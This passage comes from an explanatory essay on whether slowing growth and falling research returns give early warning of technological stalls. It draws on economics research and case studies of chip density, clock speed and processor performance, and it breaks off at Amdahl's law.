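# Lengthening doubling times and falling marginal returns as early signals of a technological stall

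## What is a stall, and what would count as a warning of one?

Many technologies improve at a roughly constant percentage a year for decades, and some then stall. A *stall* is a period of many years in which a stated performance measure hardly improves. The usual example is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, according to the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026). Drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound, which made faster passenger flight impractical.

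People who plan around a technology commonly look for two early signs of a stall. One is a falling growth rate, so that each doubling of performance takes longer than the last. The other is that each further gain takes more resources. Whether either sign is a useful warning is an empirical question, and answering it requires definitions and a way to score the warnings.

### Growth, doubling times and the S-curve

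A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) gives the standard form, with q for performance at time t and q₀ for performance at a starting date t₀:

$$q = q_0 \, e^{g(t - t_0)}$$

Here g is the growth rate. Setting q to twice q₀ and solving for the time elapsed gives the *doubling time*, 0.693 / g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 7% a year, a quantity doubles in about ten years. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites improvement rates of 3% to 65% a year across 28 fields of technology. Treated as continuous rates, these give doubling times from 23 years down to about 13 months.

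Nothing grows exponentially for ever. Long-run growth is usually pictured instead as an *S-curve*, which rises ever faster, passes an inflection point, then flattens towards a ceiling. The table gives readings every five years for a hypothetical technology on such a curve.

| Year | Performance | Gain over past five years | Doubling time at that pace (years) | Spending over past five years (millions) | Gain per million |
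|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | | | |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 70 | 30 | 6.2 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 30 | 9.7 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 120 | 20 | 19 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 130 | 10 | 43 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 35 | 131 | 1 | about 450 | 8 | 0.1 |

For the first ten years this is exponential growth. The inflection point, where absolute gains begin to shrink, comes somewhere between years 15 and 20. But the doubling time has already lengthened by year 15, while the gains are still growing. Even a steady gain of 30 lengthens it, since 30 is a smaller share of 100 than of 70. So a lengthening doubling time is, almost by construction, an earlier sign of trouble than shrinking yearly gains.

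The last column shows the *marginal return*, the extra improvement from one more unit of an input such as researchers, money or compute. The return stays at 10 units of performance per million until year 10, then falls. If it is measured in doublings instead, it falls sooner, because the first doubling took one million and the second took two. Two analysts with the same data can therefore correctly give different dates for when returns began to fall.

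*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) summarises the traditional account of why the curve bends. Progress is slow at first because engineers have yet to master the new technology, then speeds up as the technology attracts researchers and money. It slows again when the technology reaches its limits of scale or size, or when firms start investing in an alternative. In the second case, a technology can stop improving because the people working on it have left, even if it has not reached a physical limit.

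### Slowing and stopping

A *slowdown* is a lasting fall in a technology's growth rate while improvement continues. Commentators often confuse it with a stall, but the two have very different consequences. The OECD paper distinguishes them and puts numbers on both. It measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete half the time. In software engineering, that length had been doubling about every seven months. In the paper's "Progress Slows" scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In "Progress Stalls", the length of task doubles once more and then stays constant. Over five years, starting from a seven-month doubling time, the length of task would grow nearly thirtyfold under the slowdown, twofold under the stall, and about 380-fold if the trend continued unbroken. (This arithmetic is not the OECD's, and the 30% is only an illustrative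 assumption.) The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has categories for progress that has slowed, continued or taken off, but no separate one for progress that stops.

The boundary between a slowdown and a stall is not always clear. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), a philosophical study of when a line of research is exhausted, does not count slowing progress as stagnation unless the slowing lasts so long that it amounts to the same thing. In the table above, the 8% gain between years 25 and 30 could count as either a slowdown or a stall. No formula settles such cases, but stating the measure and the dates lets readers draw the line elsewhere if they disagree.

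The dates matter because flat spells are a normal part of progress. Sood and colleagues tracked 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, monitors, printers and batteries, and recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year. Performance typically stayed flat for a while and then jumped. Their estimates of the average wait between improvements range from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for the incandescent lamp. They also held back the last five years of data and used various models to forecast them. A forecast of no change had a smaller median error than the exponential curve or any of the S-curves they tried. Five flat years in a single product line are therefore weak evidence of a stall, at least for technologies like these. According to the 2016 paper that supplied the growth formula, improvement rates are reasonably consistent over time. The two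 findings need not conflict, because irregular jumps can average out to a steady rate over a long enough period. A claim of a stall has to cover a period that is long compared with the technology's usual wait between improvements.

A stall is also specific to one measure of a technology. Airliner speed stalled around 1960, but aviation as a whole did not, because airliners kept getting safer and cheaper to fly. Sometimes progress on one measure causes the stall in another. Sood and colleagues argue that when an old technology has to compete on a new quality, its progress on the old one slows. They give the example of computer monitors, where makers of cathode-ray tubes competed mainly on screen resolution until flat liquid-crystal screens offered compactness. A chart of resolution alone would not show why progress slowed.

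### What makes a sign a good warning

Nearness to a known physical limit is a third candidate, besides a lengthening doubling time and a falling marginal return. Growth rates and returns come from the technology's own record, whereas a limit comes from theory, and an engineer can sometimes calculate it before there is any trend. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) gives a reason to want such outside evidence. Extending a trend works only while the forces that produced it persist, and the trend line doesn't show whether they will. A physical limit is one of the few such forces that can be written down in advance. The airliner case suggests some care with the word "limit", because faster flight was possible after 1960 but was a poor way to carry passengers.

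To judge any of these signs, one compares when it appeared with what happened next. A hit is a sign followed by a stall within a stated period, a *false alarm* is a sign with no stall in that period, and a *missed stall* is a stall that the sign did not precede. For a hit, the *lead time* is the number of years between the date on which an observer could first have detected the sign and the start of the stall. In the invented table, the doubling time lengthens by year 15 and the stall starts at about year 30, which suggests a lead time of 15 years. With noisy data, though, an observer could mistake a rise from 5 years to 6.2 for random variation, so year 20 is a more realistic detection date. A long lead time gives more warning, but it can also mean that the sign appears while much of the improvement is still to come, as half of it was at year 15.

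A sign that appears before most stalls can still be a weak warning if it is also common in technologies that don't stall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 technologies stall within ten years, and that the sign appears in 80% of those and 50% of the rest. It then appears in 24 technologies that stall and 35 that don't. Seeing the sign raises the probability of a stall from 30% to 24 in 59, or about 41%, so anyone who predicts a stall whenever it appears will be wrong more often than right.

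The calculation is Bayes' rule, which *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies to the collapse of honey bee colonies. Put in terms of stalls, it reads:

$$P(\text{stall} \mid \text{sign}) = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{stall}) \times P(\text{stall})}{P(\text{sign})} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.59} \approx 0.41$$

The result depends heavily on the base rate, P(stall). If only 10% of technologies stalled within ten years, the same sign would raise the probability to just 15%. In the invented example, where the base rate is 30%, the absence of the sign changes the probability more than its presence does. Only six of the 41 technologies without the sign stall, so the probability drops from 30% to about 15%.

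A warning is more reliable if it requires a stronger sign, such as a doubling time that has lengthened by half rather than by a tenth. If the stronger sign appears in half of the technologies that stall and in a tenth of the others (these numbers are also invented), a technology that shows it has a 68% chance of stalling, but half of all stalls arrive without warning. Every threshold involves a trade-off between missed stalls and false alarms. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings recommend showing this trade-off as a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. A worthless sign gives a diagonal line, on which the two rates are always equal. Boettiger and Hastings add that the curve depends on the data as well as the sign, so a good indicator may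 still be useless on a short or noisy record.

The bee study divides the problem into four questions that also apply well to technology. Can this system undergo the change at all? Would the change produce the signal in theory? Could anyone detect the signal with realistic sampling and noise? Does the signal distinguish the colonies that later collapse from those that survive? People discussing technological stalls tend to focus on the second question and skip the fourth, which determines whether the signal is useful.

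### Why hindsight flatters a warning sign

Checking whether growth slowed before famous stalls can reveal only hits and missed stalls, because every case was chosen for having stalled. Finding false alarms requires looking at technologies that slowed and then recovered, and few people write histories of those. Gas-discharge lamps are one example. Sood and Tellis describe how they stagnated for many years and lost their lead to a rival type of lamp, until a substantial improvement after almost 20 years put them back in front.

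Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed by simulation that choosing cases this way can create spurious evidence, which is worse than hiding false alarms. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain threshold, and they held all conditions constant so that nothing was pushing it towards collapse. Some of the simulated populations still crashed by chance. They selected 266 of these and checked the period just before each crash for two popular warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the tendency of each reading to resemble the one before). Many of the crashed populations showed these signs significantly more strongly than identical populations that had survived. This happens because a healthy population can reach the threshold only through a quick run of losses, which looks like a trend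 in hindsight.

The fallacy in the paper's title comes from a California trial. The prosecution's mathematical witness argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) groups this error with base-rate neglect and the poor performance of medical screening for rare diseases, because each involves an imperfect test for something uncommon.

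There is no reason to expect variance or autocorrelation to behave the same way in a chart of aircraft speeds as in animal populations, but the selection problem applies to both. People will mistake a few years that were slow by chance for an early warning if a flat decade happens to follow, and forget them otherwise. Boettiger and Hastings' remedy is to repeat the experiment many times, which is feasible with lakes and laboratory cultures but not with the jet airliner.

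People judging a slowdown in hindsight can also choose the benchmark. Sood and colleagues note that Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress in computer chips, is sometimes stated as a doubling every year and sometimes as a doubling every 18 months. Over ten years the first means a thousandfold improvement and the second a hundredfold, so most outcomes can be made to fit the "law" after the fact. A popular rule for magnetic storage had density doubling every 13 months, but Sood and colleagues found that it took 28 months over their whole period. Measured against the rule, the technology's ordinary pace looks like a slowdown by half. Choosing a different start date can have the same effect, particularly if it falls in an unusually good run of years.

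The score for each case that follows (chips, aircraft speed, crop yields, drug discovery) includes the measure and its dates, the year in which an observer could first have detected each sign, and the result: a hit with its lead time, a missed stall or a false alarm. These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot provide real values for the 80% and the 50% in the invented example. Those values have to come from larger collections of technologies chosen without regard to their outcomes.

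## Can progress stay steady while each unit of research yields less?

Progress can stay steady for decades while each researcher contributes less, provided that the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. The best-known evidence comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that each doubling of the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their accounting has two factors:

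$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

*Research productivity* is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. In an influential 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, it is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same rate forever, and doubling their number would double the rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption.

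Most of the economists' data came as research spending, so they divided it by the average earnings of college-educated men in the same year to get the number of such workers the money could have hired. If a research budget rises from $10 million to $100 million while the typical salary rises from $20,000 to $100,000, the effective number of researchers only doubles, from 500 to 1,000. If they had adjusted for consumer prices instead, rising real salaries would have looked like extra research, and research productivity would have seemed to fall even if it hadn't. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as pay reflects ability.

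### Chips, crops and drugs

The working-paper version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), contains the figures below. The crop rows count only research on better seed.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Average yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −9.9% |
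| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | −7.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | −3.4% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | −6.1% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | −3.5% |

The two chip figures match because Bloom and colleagues assumed that density grew at a constant 35% a year, doubling every two years, so any rise in research effort had to appear as an equal fall in productivity. For crops, they used measured growth in yields. Corn's research productivity fell by more than its effort rose because yield growth dropped by more than half. Cotton's yield growth, by contrast, nearly tripled.

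For drugs, progress is measured by the number of new approvals each year rather than a percentage improvement. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Bloom and colleagues also looked at deaths from particular diseases. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Productivity in cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so a field's research productivity may rise before it falls.

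Falling research productivity is a weak warning sign because it is nearly universal. Bloom and colleagues also studied listed American firms, measuring progress by sales growth. Research productivity rose in only 12% of the 469 firms they could compare across three decades. Suppose it falls in 88% of technologies too, and that 30% of technologies stall within ten years, as in the earlier invented example. By Bayes' rule, seeing the fall could then raise the probability of a stall from 30% to 34% at most, even if it came before every stall. Firms are only a rough stand-in for technologies, partly because the economists left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank.

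### Why steady growth needs growing effort

Bloom and colleagues suggest that research gets harder as a technology advances. In their equation, which comes from growth models of the 1990s, the growth rate g depends on the effective number of researchers S and the level of technology A:

$$g = a \, S \, A^{-b}$$

The constant a sets the scale, and b measures how quickly research gets harder. Romer's model is the case where b is zero. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35% a year, so b is 7/35, or 0.2. At that value, each doubling of density takes about 15% more researchers than the one before, so the roughly 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014 raised the number of researchers needed nearly twentyfold. For corn, b is 7.2, so a 10% rise in yields roughly doubles the number of researchers needed to keep yields growing at the same percentage rate.

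For the growth rate g to stay constant, the research force S has to grow as fast as A^b, or b times g. For chips, that is 0.2 × 35%, or 7% a year, so the research force has to double about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the American economy as a whole (6.8% a year against 5.1%), even though b is far higher for the economy, at 3.4. This is because research productivity falls at b times g, and g, the rate of progress, was much higher for chips. For a given b, faster progress therefore makes research productivity fall faster, which strengthens the supposed warning sign.

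### What happens when effort stops growing

Suppose that S stays fixed from some date on. Each 1% rise in A now lowers the growth rate by b%, and since A grows at rate g:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -b\,g^2 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + b\,g_0\,t}$$

Here g₀ is the growth rate when effort levels off and t is the number of years since. The growth rate halves when b·g₀·t reaches 1, which takes about 14 years with the chip values of g₀ = 0.35 and b = 0.2. By then the doubling time has risen from about two years to four. It lengthens by the same amount every year, 0.693 × b, which for chips is about seven weeks. Density would still rise 32-fold over the 14 years, compared with almost 150-fold if effort had kept growing.

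The equation contains no ceiling, so growth never reaches zero. For any b below 1, even the absolute gain per year keeps increasing, so the path has no inflection point. A high b comes closer to a stall. If corn yields were growing at 1.4% a year when effort levelled off, their growth would fall to 0.7% after ten years and 0.35% after thirty, for a total gain of about 21% over the thirty years.

An abrupt stop would need another cause. One possibility is a collapse in research effort. Growth is proportional to S, so losing nine-tenths of the researchers would immediately stretch a two-year doubling time to twenty years. Another possibility is a physical or economic limit, which the equation does not include.

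Research effort was not truly frozen in any of these cases, but two crops come close. When Bloom and colleagues included research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides, effort on wheat only doubled in 40 years, and effort on cotton rose by just 70%. The equation would suggest slower yield growth for both crops. Wheat's yield growth roughly halved, but cotton's nearly tripled. Yields also depend on the weather and on farmers' choices, so neither crop is a clean test.

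If the equation is roughly right, the growth of research inputs is the quantity to watch. Research productivity in chips fell for four decades while density kept doubling, so treating that fall as a warning would have been a mistake throughout. A levelling-off in research effort is also easier to see early, because it shows up in budgets as it happens. Five years after effort stopped growing, the chip doubling time would have lengthened only from 2.0 to 2.7 years, which an observer could mistake for noise. But a levelling-off points to a slowdown, and only in some technologies to something close to a stall. Tracking inputs also doesn't show how long they can keep growing. Bloom and colleagues think that chip research grew so fast because demand for better chips did, so a forecast of inputs is partly a forecast of what customers will pay for.

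### Is exponential growth a sensible baseline?

In *Must-Read* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong called it strange to compare the research needed for early and later doublings of chip density. By his estimate, chips had become 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. He was not surprised that the next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million, would take 25 times as many researchers as the first. (The figure of 25 comes from an early draft.) He thought economists treat exponential growth as the default because such models are easy to write down.

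*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) takes the point further by supposing that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, not a fixed percentage. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so on that definition research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The essay also argues that Bloom and colleagues switched definitions. They measured medical progress in years of life because life expectancy rises linearly, but measured crop progress in percentages even though yields also rise linearly.

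Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, so they focus on exponential growth, which underlies rising living standards. They added that if a technology improves only linearly while research on it grows exponentially, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. They had already conceded in the paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

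The reply is enough for forecasting a slowdown. A lengthening doubling time means that percentage growth is falling, and Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition of an idea doesn't affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. Their objection does count against the paper's title, because the data don't show that ideas in the ordinary sense are running out.

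### How solid is the count of researchers?

The measurement of effort matters more, because the estimate of b depends on it. Guzey and colleagues showed that a few assumptions could erase the chip result. Counting only the semiconductor share of each firm's research cuts the 18-fold rise in research effort to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. If half of that research now goes into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold. If the most gifted engineers have also left for software, and the average chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears. A fourth assumption, that ageing firms have become half as efficient, would imply that chip progress is easier now than in 1971.

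Pay was supposed to correct for lost talent, but Guzey and colleagues doubt that it does. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for men with degrees. Bloom and colleagues asked in reply whether anyone really believed that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues themselves call this extremely unlikely, and offer their calculation only to show how much the estimate could change.

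The table converts the rival counts into forecasts, starting from 35% growth. The fourth row uses a different wage correction, taken from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* The values of b and the waiting times follow from the published figures by simple arithmetic.

| How effort is counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | b | Years until growth halves after a freeze |
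|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's semiconductor research alone | 347-fold | 0.39 | 7 |
| Broad count, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 0.22 | 13 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 0.19 | 15 |
| Baseline, corrected by GDP per person instead of wages | 11-fold | 0.16 | 18 |
| Semiconductor share of each firm's research | 8-fold | 0.14 | 21 |
| The same, with half going to other uses | 4-fold | 0.09 | 31 |
| The same, with a large loss of talent | none | 0 | never |

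(The baseline gives 15 years instead of 14 because b is not rounded up to 0.2.) The Intel row is a poor guide to the industry because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the research spending in 1971 and grew from there. The more plausible counts give a wait of about 13 to 31 years. The prediction of a gradual slowdown still holds, but its timing is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

Even if the count is right, the effect of adding researchers is uncertain. The survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives a more general equation, in which growth depends on S raised to a power λ. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the growth rate, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, arguing that wages already adjust for talent and that duplication matters less when a field expands gradually. If λ is 0.75, the baseline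 chip data imply a wait of about 20 years, and if it is 0.5, about 29. When researchers and chip density both grow steadily, those two trends alone can't show whether research got harder because the easy improvements were gone or because the field was crowded. The difference matters because a freeze would do much less harm in a crowded field.

Guzey and colleagues also object to the figures for the whole economy, which measure progress by total factor productivity, the output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. In the United States, this productivity measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. That is a good reason to distrust the economy-wide b of 3.4, but it doesn't affect the chip figures, which use density directly.

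### Evidence from other firms and countries

In 2020, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and also found falling research productivity. Two later studies of American firms, both using confidential census data, reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile with that finding.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that in manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the marginal return to research spending rose sharply, as did the percentage gain in productivity from each 1% of extra spending. By these measures, manufacturing did not show the second warning sign, falling marginal returns, even though growth in the wider economy had stagnated.

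In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found the familiar pattern that research inputs had tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Using patents as a measure of ideas, they then studied the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth didn't weaken either, but the part of growth that patents don't explain declined.

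Patents are an imperfect measure, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that growth could depend on ideas that firms don't patent and that are getting scarcer. Neither study tests a single technology such as chip density, where progress can be measured more directly. So they weaken the claim that research is getting less productive everywhere more than they weaken the finding for chips.

Fort and colleagues also argue that an economist who can choose a new b for each sector and period can make the equation fit any record of growth and effort, so a good fit is not evidence that the equation is true. This criticism applies to chips. The frozen-effort forecast assumes that b stays the same after effort levels off, but an estimate from years of rising effort can't show that it will. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that growth can slow for reasons outside a firm's own research, such as smaller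 benefits from other firms' ideas. If so, growth could slow even while research inputs kept rising at their usual pace.

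## Did chip trends slow before they stalled?

Bloom and colleagues assumed that chip density grew at a constant rate from 1971 to 2014, so their figures can't show whether progress slowed during that period. Other records show that the answer depends on the measure. Clock frequency stalled in about 2003, right after some of its fastest growth. Growth in the number of transistors per chip has slowed at least twice since 1965 but hasn't stalled.

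In the scores below, a doubling time that lengthens by at least half counts as a sign of a stall, and the stall must follow within ten years. Both numbers are arbitrary, and different ones would change some verdicts.

### Transistors per chip

Engineers build chips out of transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he projected 65,000 by 1975. The industry met that projection, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The doubling pattern became known as *Moore's law*.

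Moore (1975) predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. Part of the earlier gain had come from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", and he thought this could supply only one more fourfold gain. The doubling time also lengthened partly because Moore's newer figures included more microprocessors, which packed in components less densely than memory chips did.

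A doubling time twice as long easily counts as a sign of a stall, but for chips it was a false alarm. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) describes a Stanford database of 790 processors. In the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 processor in 1985, the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000, halving about every 2.1 years. The number of transistors on a processor grew 16,000-fold, doubling every 1.8 years, partly because chips got bigger. Manufacturers sped up in the 2000s, when they began releasing a new generation of smaller transistors every two years instead of every two to three.

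Intel disclosed the next lengthening in July 2015, when its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's pace was now "closer to 2½ years than two", as Fortune (2015) reported. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* said this could mean that a rival was gaining on Intel or that Moore's law was faltering. Both turned out to be partly true. Intel had planned to move to its "10-nanometre" generation (a label more than an exact size) in 2015. By August 2018, Fortune (2018) was reporting that the new chips would not reach ordinary PCs until late 2019, while Intel's competitor AMD was moving ahead. Intel therefore stalled for several years, but the industry did not. Krzanich's remark gave almost no warning of Intel's stall, because the 10-nanometre chips were already late when he made it.

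The industry's doubling time did lengthen, however. In their standard textbook on processor design, *Computer Architecture*, Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025) compare the newest Intel processor in their 2010 edition, which had 1.17 billion transistors, with Apple's M2 of 2022, which had 20 billion. That is about four doublings in twelve years, or roughly one every three years. At Moore's pace, they calculate, a 2022 processor would have had about 106 billion. The comparison may exaggerate the slowdown, since the M2 is a laptop chip and the largest server and graphics chips are much bigger. But Hennessy and colleagues expect the doubling time to keep lengthening with each new generation, even as transistor counts rise.

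A rise in doubling time from two years to three is just enough to count as an early sign of a stall. An observer could hardly have confirmed the rise before about 2020, so it is too recent to score as a correct warning or a false alarm. With a lower threshold, Krzanich's figure of 2½ years would also have counted as a sign, and it would have been a false alarm by 2025.

Marginal returns have fallen as well. In 2022, manufacturers spent about $10,000 to process a silicon wafer (the disc from which they cut chips) for the 7-nanometre generation and $16,000 for the 5-nanometre one. The newer wafer therefore had to hold 60% more working transistors to keep the cost per transistor the same. The number of researchers behind each doubling has also grown.

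Growth in memory chip capacity slowed earlier. The capacity of DRAM, a computer's main memory, used to quadruple every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. In Hennessy and colleagues' list of milestones, it rose from 256 megabits per chip in 2000 to 2,048 in 2010, doubling every 3.3 years. The next doubling listed here, from 8 gigabits to 16, took five years, from 2014 to 2019, and the 24-gigabit chip came out in 2023. Each slowdown was followed by another, but capacity still grew 50% from 2019 to 2023, so it has not stalled.

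### Clock frequency

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it performs per second. Hennessy and colleagues give the frequency of the highest-performing processors in various years, from which the doubling times can be calculated.

| Year | Processor | Frequency (MHz) | Doubling time since previous row (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Sun-4 | 16.7 | |
| 1992 | Digital Alpha 21064 | 150 | 1.9 |
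| 1996 | Digital Alpha 21164A | 500 | 2.3 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium III | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 2003 | Intel Pentium 4 Xeon | 3,200 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | Intel Xeon | 3,300 | about 160 |
| 2022 | Intel Xeon | 3,200 | none (it fell) |

Someone following these record-holders in 2000 would have seen the doubling time lengthen from 2.3 years to 4 and might have predicted a stall. By 2003, the year the stall began, frequency was doubling faster than at any other point in the table, so the same person would probably have withdrawn that prediction.

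Record clock speeds grew slowly in the late 1990s partly because Intel was catching up with Digital's Alpha chips, which had run at unusually high frequencies. Intel's processors went from 25 MHz in 1989 to 66 in 1993, 200 in 1997 and 1,500 in 2001, so their doubling time shortened from 2.9 years to 2.5 and then to 1.4. Growth was a little slower between 2001 and 2003, but two years are too few to establish a change, so Intel's doubling times gave no usable warning of the stall.

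Danowitz and colleagues date the stagnation to 2000, but 2003 fits the fastest chips better because Intel's frequencies more than doubled between those years. Growth had been so rapid, they explain, because designers were splitting the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps, a technique called pipelining. The 80386 had two stages, and the last generation of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. If frequency had risen only as fast as the transistors themselves, processors would have run at around 500 MHz in 2012. Much of the growth before the stall therefore came from doing less work in each step, so frequency rose faster than processors improved.

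Frequency stopped rising because engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to offset the extra heat from faster switching, and chips were already near the limit of practical cooling. Since 2008, Intel has let its chips run faster in short bursts until they get too warm, but even this "Turbo" frequency rose only about 2% a year between 2011 and 2022.

Rising heat was a form of falling marginal return, since each increase in frequency required more power, and it was visible long before the stall. Power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between the 80386 and 2005, according to Danowitz and colleagues. But frequency kept climbing through nearly all of that rise, so an observer could have inferred from the heat trend that a problem was coming, but not when. An engineer who also knew how much heat a fan could remove would have had a better basis for predicting the date.

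### Single-processor performance

Frequency matters less to users than how long a program takes to run. The usual measure is SPEC, a set of standard programs that manufacturers have used to compare machines since 1989. Hennessy and colleagues divide the record into five periods:

| Period | Performance growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 |
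| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 |

The doubling time roughly doubled in 2003 and nearly doubled again in 2011. No stall followed within ten years of the first break, so the rule used here counts that break as a false alarm. It would still have been a good reason to expect slower progress, because growth never recovered. Growth fell by more than half from its rate during the 1986–2003 boom, but this only returned it to what had been normal before 1986.

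Ekman, Warg and Nilsson (2004), in *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth*, found a sign of slowing before 2003. They calculated that performance had grown by more than 50% a year between 1985 and 1996 but by only 41% a year between 1996 and 2004, "with signs of a continuing decline". They were right about the decline, but their figures imply that the doubling time had lengthened by only about a fifth, and growth had already dropped to its new rate by the time they published.

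Other analyses of the period disagree about whether the early slowdown happened. The record-holding machines in Hennessy and colleagues' chart imply performance growth of about 49% a year from 1986 to 1996 and 44% from 1996 to 2003, a smaller change than Ekman and colleagues found. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing on Programming, 2012) shows no slowdown until 2004. Its trend line, drawn by eye, has mainstream processors improving 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or 52% a year, and then by 21% a year. Analysts still disagreed about a change of this size years later, with all the data available, so nobody could have relied on it in 2000.

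The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded from manufacturers' plans and private conversations with them that a new era of modest improvement had begun. Improvement did remain modest over the next four years.

Judging a stall as it happens is no easier. In the previous edition of their textbook, from 2017, Hennessy and Patterson put growth in processor performance since 2015 at 3.5% a year. At that rate, performance would take 20 years to double, which many people would call a stall. The latest edition, with several more years of chips to measure, gives 9%. The Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) likewise describes continuing gains in SPEC results for 9,161 processors between 2017 and 2024. It suggests that larger caches, faster memory and better prediction of a program's next steps may explain the gains.

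The recent figures probably overstate how much individual processors have improved. Since 2007, the programs with the fastest SPEC results have automatically spread some of their work across several processors on the same chip. Better compilers (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip) also account for some of the gains. Danowitz and colleagues found that they raised scores on one SPEC program 18-fold on the same hardware. A single processor running unchanged software could be closer to a stall than 9% a year suggests.

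### Why computing kept getting cheaper

After 2003, manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they couldn't use them to run one processor much faster, so they added more processors instead. In 2004 Intel cancelled its high-performance single-processor projects and joined other firms in putting several processors, or *cores*, on each chip.

Slowing a chip down reduces its power use much more than its speed. The power used for switching is proportional to frequency times the square of the voltage, and a lower frequency allows a lower voltage. In an example from Hennessy and colleagues, cutting both by 15% reduces power to 61% of its original level. Two cores running at 85% of full speed would therefore use 22% more power than one core at full speed, and could do up to 70% more work.

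The catch is that two cores help only if a program can divide its work between them. *Amdahl's law* gives the speedup from n cores when a fraction f of the work can run in parallel:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/n}$$

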